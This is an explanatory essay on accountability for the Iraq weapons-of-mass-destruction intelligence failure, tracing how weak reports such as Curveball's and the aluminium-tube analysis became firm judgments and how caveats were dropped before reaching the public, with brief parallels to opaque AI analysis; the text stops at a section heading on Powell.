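# Acting on intelligence that leaders cannot check: accountability after the Iraq weapons failure, and its lessons for AI analysis

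## What leaders were told about Iraq's weapons and what was found

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, with the United Kingdom as its main partner, and overthrew the government of Saddam Hussein. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair justified the war mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning chemical and biological weapons, and might later have a nuclear one. They based this claim on the work of their intelligence services and could not verify it themselves, and it was wrong. The war has since become a standard case for studying who should be held accountable when a leader acts on analysis that he cannot check. The same question arises when the analysis comes from an AI system whose reasoning officials cannot inspect.

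Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and against Iraqi Kurds at Halabja in 1988. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UN inspectors destroyed a great deal of banned material before they left in December 1998, but some remained unaccounted for. The British Government's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the September 2002 paper that became known as the September dossier, put the missing material at up to 360 tonnes of bulk chemical agent and over 30,000 special munitions. After the inspectors left, the British and American governments depended largely on secret intelligence for newer information.

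### How a report reaches a leader

An intelligence report is a single item from a source, such as an agent's story, an intercepted message or a satellite image. An assessment is the analysts' written judgment of what the available reports show when taken together. Leaders see some reports but mostly read assessments.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) described how American agencies routinely produced analysis. Software searched the agencies' databases and gave each analyst a daily file on his or her subject. The analyst drafted a paper and a manager approved it, often without having read the reports it was based on. Managers checked newcomers' work more closely, but tended to edit senior analysts' papers without reviewing the substance. Unless other agencies also reviewed a paper, one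 analyst's view could reach the president without any equally expert colleague having checked it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote mainly for the White House, the Defense Intelligence Agency for the defence secretary, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) for the secretary of state.

The most direct channel was the President's Daily Brief, a short set of highly classified items for the president and a few others. Little is public about what Bush read in it on Iraq. The Senate committee asked for the relevant briefs, but the White House refused. The committee wrote that without them it could not fully determine whether the agencies' judgments had reached policymakers properly.

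A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) takes longer to produce and is more formal. It is the most authoritative joint assessment the US intelligence agencies produce. One official manages the drafting. The agencies comment on the draft, then meet to debate the text, and an agency that fails to persuade the others may record its dissent in a footnote. Outside experts usually read the draft. A board of agency heads then approves it under the Director of Central Intelligence, then George Tenet, and the estimate is formally his. The officials who manage NIEs told the Senate committee that they would ideally have about three months to produce one.

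The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq took under three weeks. Four senators, beginning with Richard Durbin on 9 September 2002, requested it because Congress was about to debate a war. The White House had not asked for one. Work started by 12 September, and the drafters borrowed language from existing papers to save time. They circulated a draft on 23 September, held a single all-day meeting with analysts on the 25th, and had the board's approval on 1 October. They did not consult a panel of outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that oversees NIEs later said such a panel would have been "an amen chorus", since nobody held a different view.

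The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review after its chairman, Lord Butler, describes how intelligence reached British ministers. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) runs agents abroad, GCHQ intercepts communications, and the Defence Intelligence Staff does much of the technical analysis. In the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, an Assessments Staff of about 30 officials on loan from other departments drafts assessments from this material, and specialists debate the drafts. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which includes the heads of the agencies and senior officials from the policy departments, agrees the final text at its weekly meeting and sends it to ministers.

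Unlike an American assessment, a British one carries no dissents. The JIC issues a single position. If its members remain unsure, they may set out alternative readings, but they do not record who favours which. The committee also had no fixed vocabulary. Some readers told Butler's team that they saw important distinctions between "intelligence indicates" and "intelligence shows", but the team also heard that the drafters simply wrote in their natural language.

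Almost all of this stayed secret until 2002. The September dossier was a new kind of document, public but based largely on JIC work. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) dates the decision to publish it to 3 September 2002. Responsibility then passed to the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, who wrote everything except Blair's foreword. Drafts followed on 10, 17 and 19 September.

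### The judgments

In the National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies wrote flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". They assessed that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin, cyclosarin and VX. They estimated that it probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it less than a year old, but admitted in the same sentence that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile. They judged that research, production and weaponisation were all active in the biological weapons programme, and that most parts of it were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. They also thought mobile plants could probably make as much biological agent in three to six months as Iraq had produced in all the years before that war.

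The agencies were more divided on nuclear weapons. All agreed that Iraq did not have one. Most judged that it had restarted its nuclear programme around the end of 1998 and would probably have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within months to a year if it could buy the fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at a weapon's core) abroad. They relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they took to be parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably unrelated to the nuclear programme, though it agreed that the programme was under way. INR went further. It judged that the evidence was not enough to show any comprehensive effort to get a bomb, and it considered the tubes far more likely to be for artillery rockets.

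The agencies also rated their confidence in their judgments. *Key Judgments*, which the White House declassified and King (2003) then entered in the Congressional Record, shows that they claimed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in their estimate of when it would have a nuclear bomb. They had low confidence about what Saddam would do with these weapons, including when he would use them, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share them with al-Qaeda.

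The British Government's dossier made much the same case on chemical and biological weapons. It said Iraq had continued to produce both kinds of agent, had mobile laboratories, and could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Scarlett's text gave no figure for the current stockpile. On nuclear weapons, the dossier was in places more cautious than the American estimate. It said Iraq could not build a bomb while sanctions remained effective. Without them, Iraq would need at least five years to make its own fissile material, but might build a bomb in one to two years if it got the material from abroad. The dossier reported that Iraq had sought 60,000 or more aluminium tubes, but said there was no definitive intelligence linking them to a nuclear programme. One of its main judgments was that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa, a claim that INR called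 "highly dubious" in an annex to the American estimate. In the foreword, which he signed, Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

### From the summer of 2002 to the invasion

- **August 2002.** Vice President Dick Cheney declares publicly that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, points out that Cheney made such claims before the NIE existed, which leaves it unclear how far the estimate moved anyone in the administration.
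- **12 September.** Bush challenges the United Nations to deal with Iraq.
- **24 September.** Blair publishes the dossier and presents it to the House of Commons, which the Speaker has recalled for the debate; Hansard's *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) has his statement.
- **1 October.** The agency heads approve the NIE.
- **10 and 11 October.** The House of Representatives and then the Senate vote to authorise the president to use force.
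- **8 November.** The Security Council adopts resolution 1441, which gives Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Inspectors return later that month.
- **Late January 2003.** Blair accepts an American timetable for military action by mid-March, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016).
- **5 February.** Secretary of State Colin Powell sets out the American case to the Security Council.
- **7 March.** Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, tells the Council that his inspectors have found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.
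- **17 to 20 March.** The British Cabinet decides to join the invasion on the 17th and the Commons endorses the decision on the 18th. The invasion begins on the night of the 19th.

### What the searchers found

The American defence secretary and Tenet then commissioned the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector who led the group by the end, writes in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* that it worked from May 2003 to September 2004. According to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004), he told a Senate committee on 6 October 2004 that Iraq had given up its weapons in 1991 and had no stockpiles and no active chemical, biological or nuclear programme when it was invaded.

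The Iraq Survey Group found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile on its own initiative in 1991, and it saw no credible sign that production had ever resumed. The British government had believed that Iraq was hiding up to 20 Scud-type missiles, and the American government had believed it was hiding up to a few dozen. The group found no evidence that Iraq had any after 1991. It did find designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, well over the UN limit, but none had reached production.

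*Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the group's final report, concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions first and then rebuild his weapons capability, mainly with Iran in mind. This finding rests on weaker evidence than the one about stockpiles. Iraq had no written plan for a revival and no identifiable group of planners. The analysts relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, many of whom feared prosecution. These officials said they knew Saddam's wishes from long association and from a few firm remarks. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer could not rule out that some weapons from before 1991 remained hidden or that weapons had been moved abroad, though he thought either unlikely.

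### Why a leader cannot check an assessment

Secrecy makes intelligence hard for leaders to check. Blair wrote in his foreword that the agencies could not be specific about their sources, but that he and other ministers had been briefed in detail on the intelligence and were "satisfied as to its authority". A prime minister has few options other than to trust the people who brief him, because generally only the agency that runs an agent can test whether he has access to what he describes, understands it, or is inventing it for money. The agent's information may also have passed through two or three other people before a case officer wrote it down. Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors described a less obvious problem, which is that sources can seem to confirm each other when they rest on the same evidence. If an agent reports that a factory has started up and a satellite image shows trucks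 moving around it, a reader sees two sources in agreement, but both may be based only on the movement of the trucks.

The subject matter was also technical. Whether an aluminium tube would work as a centrifuge rotor is an engineering question, and the American government's own specialists disagreed with most of the agencies about it. Calling in an expert does not always help. During the Second World War, Britain's leading rocket authority insisted that the object visible on German test stands could not be a rocket. He was the wrong man to ask, though nobody realised it, because he knew only solid-fuel rockets and the V-2 burned liquid fuel, a field in which Britain had no experts.

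Members of Congress also had little time, voting within eleven days of the estimate's approval. Some of what leaders most wanted to know could not be checked at all, because Saddam's intentions if attacked were a matter of judgment, however good the sources. The Butler committee warned that secrecy can lend intelligence a "mystique of omniscience", when it may be incomplete in ways its reader cannot detect.

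This kind of analysis is opaque, meaning its user cannot see how the conclusion was reached. It may be opaque because it relies on secret sources or on a computer model whose workings nobody can read.

### What it means to hold someone accountable

People often use "accountability" loosely to mean good government. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has a duty to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these parts is not accountability under this definition.

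The September dossier was not an act of accountability by this test. It gave the public a good deal of information, but openness alone does not give anyone the power to question or judge. Bovens also takes accountability to concern past conduct. Consequences must be possible, but they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation or having to explain oneself on television. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister.

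Each part of the definition was hard to apply to the Iraq case. A forum can question an actor properly only if it can see what the actor saw, but the White House kept the president's briefs from the Senate committee. The British government refused the Foreign Affairs Committee direct access to JIC assessments, though the Foreign Secretary read its members a few extracts from one in private. Butler's team saw the papers, but Blair had set it up and it reported to him. It was also unclear whose conduct was in question. A leader could explain his decision by pointing to the assessment, the people who wrote it could point to the reports, and the officers who supplied the reports could point to an agent whom no forum would ever meet.

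The main official investigations reported as follows:

- House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, 7 July 2003
- Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of British parliamentarians that the prime minister appointed, September 2003
- Hutton Inquiry, into the death of the British weapons expert David Kelly, 28 January 2004
- Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 9 July 2004, with further reports from 2006 to 2008
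- Butler Review, 14 July 2004
- Robb–Silberman Commission, which Bush appointed, 31 March 2005
- Iraq Inquiry, or Chilcot Inquiry after its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, 6 July 2016

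## How weak reports became firm judgments

Two of these inquiries traced the assessments back to the intelligence reports they were based on. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence read about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reporting, then asked the agencies for anything that contradicted their conclusions. Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors obtained both the reports that British agencies had accepted and those they had rejected. The senators concluded that most of the major judgments in the NIE either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them, though they found the judgments on missiles reasonable. Three cases are documented well enough to show who knew the evidence was weak and who did not.

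### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants came mostly from one man, an Iraqi engineer and defector code-named Curveball. From 2000 he told a foreign intelligence service that he had worked on a project to build seven such plants, and that one had started production as early as 1997.

American agencies had no direct access to Curveball. He spoke English and Arabic, and the foreign intelligence service that debriefed him recorded his words in another European language. The Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's branch for human sources, translated the write-ups into English and passed them on, 112 in all. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that the repeated translation had caused misunderstandings.

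Curveball's reports changed what the agencies were willing to write. In December 2000 they said they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents, though one credible source suggested that it had. By October 2002 they wrote that Iraq had biological weapons, and they attributed their information about mobile plants to multiple sources. An INR analyst later said that, without Curveball, the remaining evidence would have been that Iraq had a motive to build mobile plants and was trying to buy parts that would suit them.

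The other sources added little. A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, had described mobile research laboratories but said nothing about production. His American debriefer suspected that someone had coached him. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that his information was unreliable and in places "pure fabrication", but the NIE cited him five months later. Another asylum seeker supplied a single report on mobile plants, and nobody had evaluated his reliability. Satellite images showed buildings at the places Curveball had named, and analysts took this as corroboration. The images confirmed that he knew the sites, but when analysts examined the images, they found no sign of the plants.

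The only American intelligence official who met Curveball before the war was a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA. When they met in May 2000, Curveball had a terrible hangover, and the specialist wondered whether he was an alcoholic. He also thought that Curveball's case officer had "fallen in love with his asset" and no longer doubted anything Curveball said. He later learned that the foreign intelligence service was having trouble handling Curveball and was trying to establish whether he was who he claimed to be. The specialist argued about this with the CIA's lead biological weapons analyst, who replied that the agency had other sources the specialist did not know about. On 4 February 2003, the day before Powell described the mobile plants to the Security Council, the specialist emailed his doubts to the deputy chief of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons.

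Few people outside the CIA knew any of this. The agency's operations directorate did not circulate the cables about Curveball's credibility to analysts elsewhere. The INR analyst had not heard about the drinking. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had written an evaluation noting inconsistencies in the reports, but the officer responsible for collecting the reports could not recall the evaluation. In December 2003 the same officer told the Senate committee that Curveball had never claimed his project made biological agents. The Defense HUMINT Service withdrew that statement a month later, and the officer explained that he had misread some of the reports in haste.

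The British received Curveball's account through the same kind of arrangement, and SIS could not question him until well after the invasion. For two years the JIC noted that nobody had corroborated his account. In September 2002, an established source passed on a new informant's description of mobile fermenters, supposedly for making a protein supplement for food and animal feed. The informant was suspicious of them but did not connect them with weapons. The JIC and the drafters of the dossier treated this as support for Curveball's account.

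When SIS finally spoke to Curveball, it found that the reports had misstated an important technical detail. The plants he described would have produced a wet slurry, which keeps for less time than dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. Even if true, his story was therefore poor evidence that Iraq held recently made stocks. Yet the Butler committee found that every JIC assessment of actual biological production had depended on it. The Iraq Survey Group visited nearly all the Baghdad-area sites he had linked to the programme. Two did not match his description, and people he had named as participants denied that the programme existed.

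### The aluminium tubes

The dispute over the tubes was different because both sides had the measurements. In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy the tubes, made of an alloy called 7075-T6. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose, since the alloy can be used in centrifuges. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", relying largely on one centrifuge analyst. The Department of Energy published its own analysis the next day. It thought another use more likely, and within a month it had found that Iraq had bought similar tubes for years to make an 81 mm artillery rocket. Iraq had 66,737 such tubes in 1996.

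The measurements that the Senate committee collected show why the two agencies could look at the same object and disagree.

| | Length | Inner diameter | Outer diameter | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy from 2001 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Tubes Iraq declared for rockets in 1996 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Closest Zippe centrifuge rotor | 332 mm | 74.2 mm | 76.2 mm | 1 mm |
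| Beams centrifuge rotor | about 900 mm | 69.85 mm | 76.2 mm | 3.175 mm |

CIA analysts pointed out that the tubes' inner diameter nearly matched a rotor by the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe, and that their length and wall thickness resembled an older American design by Jesse Beams. Both observations were correct, but only the rocket matched the tubes as a whole. When the Energy Department's analysts asked which centrifuge Iraq was supposed to be building, the CIA's analyst said that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate. The CIA's comparison chart, which the drafters reprinted in the NIE, left out the rocket tubes. It also listed Zippe's rotor walls as up to 2.8 mm thick. When Energy Department analysts contacted Zippe, he said they were never more than 1 mm.

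The Energy Department accepted that Iraq could in theory make centrifuges from the tubes, but objected that this would be a very bad way to do it. One analyst's first reaction was that if Iraq really meant to build centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes". The walls were three times too thick, which would make each rotor about three times as heavy and force engineers to redesign the suspension. The alloy would perform about half as well as the steel and carbon fibre Iraq had worked with before 1991. To enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, Iraq would need more than 12,000 to 16,000 machines, and only Russia and a European consortium were known to run more than 10,000. There was also no sign that Iraq was buying the tens of thousands of end caps and bearings that so many rotors would require.

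The CIA's better argument was that Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances than a simple rocket needs. The Army's experts on ground weapons agreed that such tubes were a poor choice for rockets, but their analyst had not read the Energy Department's papers and did not know the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket Iraq was copying, which uses the same alloy and dimensions. American rocket engineers told the Senate committee that the tubes would make perfectly good rockets and that an inexperienced designer would tend to ask for too much precision. In early 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found documents in Baghdad that explained the tight tolerances. A ministry had ordered improvements to the rocket without major design changes, and the engineer felt able to improve only the tolerances.

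The CIA also tested the tubes, without inviting the Energy Department. Its centrifuge analyst explained, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The CIA reported in January 2003 that the tubes had spun successfully at 90,000 revolutions per minute, the speed such a centrifuge would need. A corrected report in May, after the invasion, disclosed 31 tests. Only one of them had run a tube at that speed without visible deformation, and it did so for 65 minutes. The tubes that the CIA spun until they failed gave way at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department wanted a margin of about 20%, or 108,000, because a working rotor has to spin constantly for years.

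The objections took a long time to reach senior officials. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes, none with a new argument for the centrifuge theory. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not see or answer them. Tenet, who was supposed to advise the president on behalf of all the agencies, told the senators that he first heard of the disagreement in mid-September 2002, some 17 months after it began. The Energy Department and INR then recorded their dissents in the NIE.

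British analysts had much of the same information but reached a more cautious conclusion. The JIC consulted a former British Nuclear Fuels expert and noted that the tubes would need modification. In March 2002 it gave ministers a caution about the tubes' purpose, which the dossier later repeated. The Butler committee thought the JIC had been right to consider a nuclear use. It found the evidence that the tubes were for rockets overwhelming, though some of the evidence still puzzled it. For example, rocket experts had told it that steel would be a better material, whereas the American engineers called aluminium the usual choice for cheap rockets.

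### The report the specialists could not see

On 11 September 2002, while officials were drafting the dossier, SIS issued a report from what it called "a new source on trial". The source said Iraq had sped up production of chemical and biological agents and was building more facilities across the country. He had also promised important further intelligence soon. To protect him, SIS sent the report to a very small group of senior readers.

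That circle excluded Brian Jones, who headed the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that dealt with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Jones came back from leave on 18 September, six days before publication, to find his staff worried that the draft dossier claimed more than the intelligence supported. The next day he wrote that they had seen nothing that "shows" Iraq had continued to make chemical agents between 1998 and 2002, "although our judgement is that it has probably done so". His managers replied that a report he had not been shown justified the firmer wording. Britain's leading government specialists on the subject were now taking a conclusion on trust, much as a prime minister does, because someone assured them that the evidence existed.

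The chief of SIS, by his own account, stressed to Blair in a briefing on 12 September that the source was promising but unproven. The Butler committee suspected that the report nonetheless carried more weight than it would have at a quieter time. It had arrived too late for the JIC's assessment of 9 September, but it gave the dossier's drafters significant assurance that production was under way. JIC members had no reason to know that the specialists had never examined the report.

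SIS withdrew the report in July 2003, along with a second from the same source, because it no longer trusted the chain of people behind them. When its officers interviewed the man who had supposedly supplied the information, he denied having done so. Blair and his defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, learned of the withdrawal only through the Butler Review in 2004. The Butler committee accepted that SIS had good reason to protect a promising new agent, but thought it could still have let a few cleared experts read the report. The committee also said that SIS had lost the help of the people best placed to test the source.

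### A belief that nobody tested

These mistakes all favoured the cONCLUSION that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The Senate committee attributed this to "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way members of a group shift their opinions towards what they take to be the consensus. Analysts, their managers and the officers who gathered intelligence had all started from the belief that the programmes existed. They had reasons to believe this, since Iraq had lied about its weapons before 1991, its nuclear programme had then turned out to be further advanced than the agencies thought, and critics had recently blamed the agencies for failing to piece together the clues to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

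The agencies' belief that Iraq had banned weapons shaped the intelligence they collected. They told officers running human sources to find out how many weapons Iraq had and where it was hiding them, but never to find out whether it had any. Analysts and collectors tended to assume that a source who denied the programmes existed was lying or ill informed, and to value one who confirmed them. The agencies had established ways to challenge a consensus, such as "red teams" that argue the opposing case, but did not use them. The nearest thing to an outside check on the tubes took place on 16 September 2002, when the CIA gave its own material to some of its contractors, who endorsed its view the next day.

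A similar bias led people to infer that Iraq had a weapon from its technical ability to make one. In *The Butler report*, Ron Manley, a former weapons inspector, gives the example of the nerve agent VX. He recalls that in 1997 an international group of experts decided that because Iraqi chemists understood how to make VX, Iraq must have been capable of making it on an industrial scale. Officials later said that Iraq had done so and had hidden the results. Iraq said it had made only three or four tonnes of poor-quality agent, which soon decomposed. Manley thinks people who had run a VX plant might have believed this, but few such people were left in countries that had given up chemical weapons long ago.

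Britain's checks on sources had also weakened. SIS once had separate desks to judge the quality of its agents' reports. In the mid-1990s it merged them into the teams that ran the agents, whose leaders were responsible for output. One witness told the Butler committee that increasingly junior officers did the checking. The chief of SIS defended the reorganisation but conceded that inexperience and pressure to produce had affected one Iraq case. After the war SIS rechecked its main sources. Two that it still considered reliable had given a less worrying picture of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons than the sources it had come to doubt.

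Once analysts were sure the weapons existed, they could explain a lack of evidence as successful hiding. The NIE said they were probably "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's weapons efforts because of its "vigorous" deception. They had some reason to think so, since Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and after the invasion American troops dug a complete fighter aircraft out of the sand. But the agencies had no clear evidence of either the weapons or a vigorous campaign to hide them, and they used each assumption to support the other. They also read Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of guilt, although Iraq bought legal goods the same way, partly because UN procedures were slow and partly because officials could take a cut.

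### What happens when judgments are stacked

The NIE's figure of 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent rested on a particularly long chain of judgments. Analysts saw a certain type of tanker truck at suspect sites and judged it a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical munitions in the spring of 2002. They relied largely on that judgment to conclude that Iraq had resumed production and added to its stockpile. Kerr notes that the trucks could have been there for decontamination, which would suggest chemical weapons, or for fire control. The Senate committee called building one judgment on another "layering". It did not object to the practice, which analysts often cannot avoid, but readers of the final judgment could not see how much doubt had accumulated.

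Doubt accumulates quickly across a chain of judgments. Suppose an analyst makes four linked judgments, each 80% likely if the one before it is right. The chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so at least one is probably wrong. These numbers are only an illustration, because the agencies did not assign any to their judgments about the tanker trucks. The final claim could also be more likely than 41%, since Iraq could have had a stockpile even if the trucks were there to put out fires. But an analyst would need separate evidence to claim a higher probability, and the committee found very little that was direct or credible.

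A different error is to count repeated reports as independent evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the odds on a claim by the strength of each new piece of evidence. A report favours a claim 4 to 1 if it is four times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. Two independent reports of that strength raise even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the second report only repeats the first and comes from the same source, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Analysts could use Curveball's 112 reports to check whether his story was consistent, but not to corroborate it.

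The same rule shows roughly how much the specialist's doubts about Curveball should have weakened his report. Suppose an honest source would report mobile plants 80% of the time if they existed and 20% of the time, by mistake, if they did not, which gives the same 4 to 1 ratio as before. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the source is a fabricator, who would tell the story 80% of the time regardless. The report is then 80% likely if the plants exist and 50% likely if they do not, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. It would raise the probability that the plants exist from 50% to about 62%, compared with 80% for an analyst who never heard the doubts.

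### Would better analysis have reached a different answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis has argued that correcting these faults would have made the analysts less confident, but they would still have concluded that Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction.

The views of people who objected at the time support his argument. Jones, who opposed the wording of the dossier, thought Iraq had "probably" gone on making chemical agents. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. No agency significantly dissented from the biological judgments in the NIE. Even the Senate committee, writing after the searches had failed, called it reasonable to have thought that Iraq had kept some of its old weapons, though it criticised the agencies for presenting their judgments as facts.

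But these opinions were less independent than they look. The sceptics read the same reports as everyone else, including some that SIS later withdrew or came to doubt, and most of them started from the same assumption. If several experts say "probably" because they have read the same bad source, their agreement is not independent confirmation, just as the two reports from one informant did not confirm each other.

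Jervis's argument is strongest on chemical weapons, because Iraq had used them before and had never accounted for all its old stocks. On biological weapons, the INR analyst's account leaves only a motive and some procurement once Curveball is removed, which is too little to support "probably". On nuclear weapons the argument largely fails. INR saw the same evidence as the other agencies and dissented, and the senators later found that the intelligence did not support the claim of a revived programme at all. Better analysis was therefore available in 2002, and it reached a different answer.

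How confident analysts should have been also depended on the date. Suppose an analyst in October 2002 put the chance of hidden weapons at 80%, or 4 to 1, and inspectors returned in November and found nothing. If they had an even chance of finding something when weapons were there, the odds should fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second independent search with the same result would bring the odds down to even. Only someone certain that Iraq could hide everything would leave the estimate unchanged. When the inspectors found no sign of weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the NIE, many analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. When the IAEA concluded that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA suggested that Iraq had fooled the IAEA.

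## How caveats were lost on the way to the public

The assessments that leaders received in 2002 were overconfident, but they did include caveats about how uncertain a judgment was or how little evidence supported it. The public heard far fewer of these caveats. Politicians left many out when they spoke, and intelligence officials had already removed others while rewriting secret papers for publication.

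### Inside the NIE

Some caveats disappeared before the agencies published anything. An NIE opens with a few pages of key judgments, and an INR analyst told the Senate committee that many readers read only those pages. He thought the drafters could have made them reflect the full text better if they had had more time.

Iraq's drones are a good example. In the main text, the agencies wrote that they were concerned about Iraq's small drones because it had once configured such aircraft to carry biological agents. In the key judgments, they wrote that Iraq was developing one "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". The Air Force, which had the government's drone experts, dissented in a footnote, saying the aircraft was mainly for reconnaissance. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed with the Air Force but did not join the footnote, because they saw nothing to object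 to in the main text. INR's drone analyst also agreed but did not join it, because the Air Force had already made the point. Readers therefore saw one agency dissenting, although analysts at two others shared its view.

The agencies also wrote that an attempt to buy American mapping software "strongly suggests" Iraq was looking into drone missions against the United States. CIA analysts knew that the buyer might not have understood what he was ordering. On the day the agency heads met to approve the NIE, one analyst proposed deleting "strongly". The official managing the estimate got the proposal only after the meeting and took it to Tenet and Tenet's deputy, who kept the wording because another line said the agencies were still collecting information about the purchase. In a new estimate in January 2003, the agencies wrote only that the software "could support" such flights.

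### The white paper

On 4 October 2002, three days after the agency heads approved the NIE, Tenet published an unclassified white paper on Iraq's weapons. It also served as the public version of the NIE that Congress had asked for. But work on it had begun in May, at the request of a committee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, compared a July draft with the published text and found that the draft already contained much of the argument. The draft lacked a strong summary, so officials adapted the NIE's key judgments to provide one. In the extracts below, BW and CW stand for biological and chemical weapons.

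| Classified NIE | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
| "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", it is probably 100 to 500 tonnes | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" |
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
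| The Energy Department thinks the aluminium tubes are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" the tubes are probably for conventional weapons |
| The Air Force thinks the new drone is mainly for reconnaissance | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological agents |

The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) lists five findings that lost the words "we judge" or "we assess" in the public version. The drafters of that version also left out the box in which the agencies rated their confidence. They omitted the judgment that Saddam was, for now, stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, and they added that he could use biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland". Some of their cuts made the paper less alarming, such as the removal of a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

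Intelligence officials made these edits. The official in charge told the Senate committee that he had asked for "we" to be removed purely for style. He said he did not know which agency's name the paper would carry, so readers might not know who "we" were, and he thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that the claims were judgments. But in 1998 the agencies had published a white paper on the same subject that used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, using phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". The 2002 drafters could have done the same. Prados also found that changes made after July closely followed comments from the Pentagon's policy office, so the editors may not have been the only people who wanted a firmer text.

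The officials had a different reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. They thought that if Iraq learned an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. This is hard to reconcile with the published text, where Iraq could already read that some American specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. The text left American readers unaware that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts. The word "most" was also misleading, because the four agencies that analysed all the evidence on the tubes were evenly split. The majority came from counting two other agencies that mainly collect intelligence.

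Reports continued to omit dissents after October. Kerr notes that INR's objection to the claim about African uranium was missing from some later reports, including the CIA's analysis of Iraq's December weapons declaration.

### What Bush and Cheney said

Leaders had started speaking without caveats before the white paper came out. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment date the change to mid-2002 and found no new evidence in the agencies' public reports to explain it. On 26 August, Cheney told a veterans' convention that "we now know" Saddam had resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons (Mukhopadhyay, 2003). He cited defectors, including Saddam's son-in-law. But the son-in-law was murdered on Saddam's orders in February 1996, nearly three years before most agencies thought the programme had restarted, so he could not have witnessed its revival.

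On 7 October Bush said in Cincinnati that "we've learned" Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in bomb-making, poisons and gases. The NIE included warnings about the reliability of this information, but Bush repeated none of them, according to sources quoted in NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. The politicians were responsible for these omissions and cannot blame the white paper, since the president and vice president had access to the classified text.

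### Powell at the Security Council

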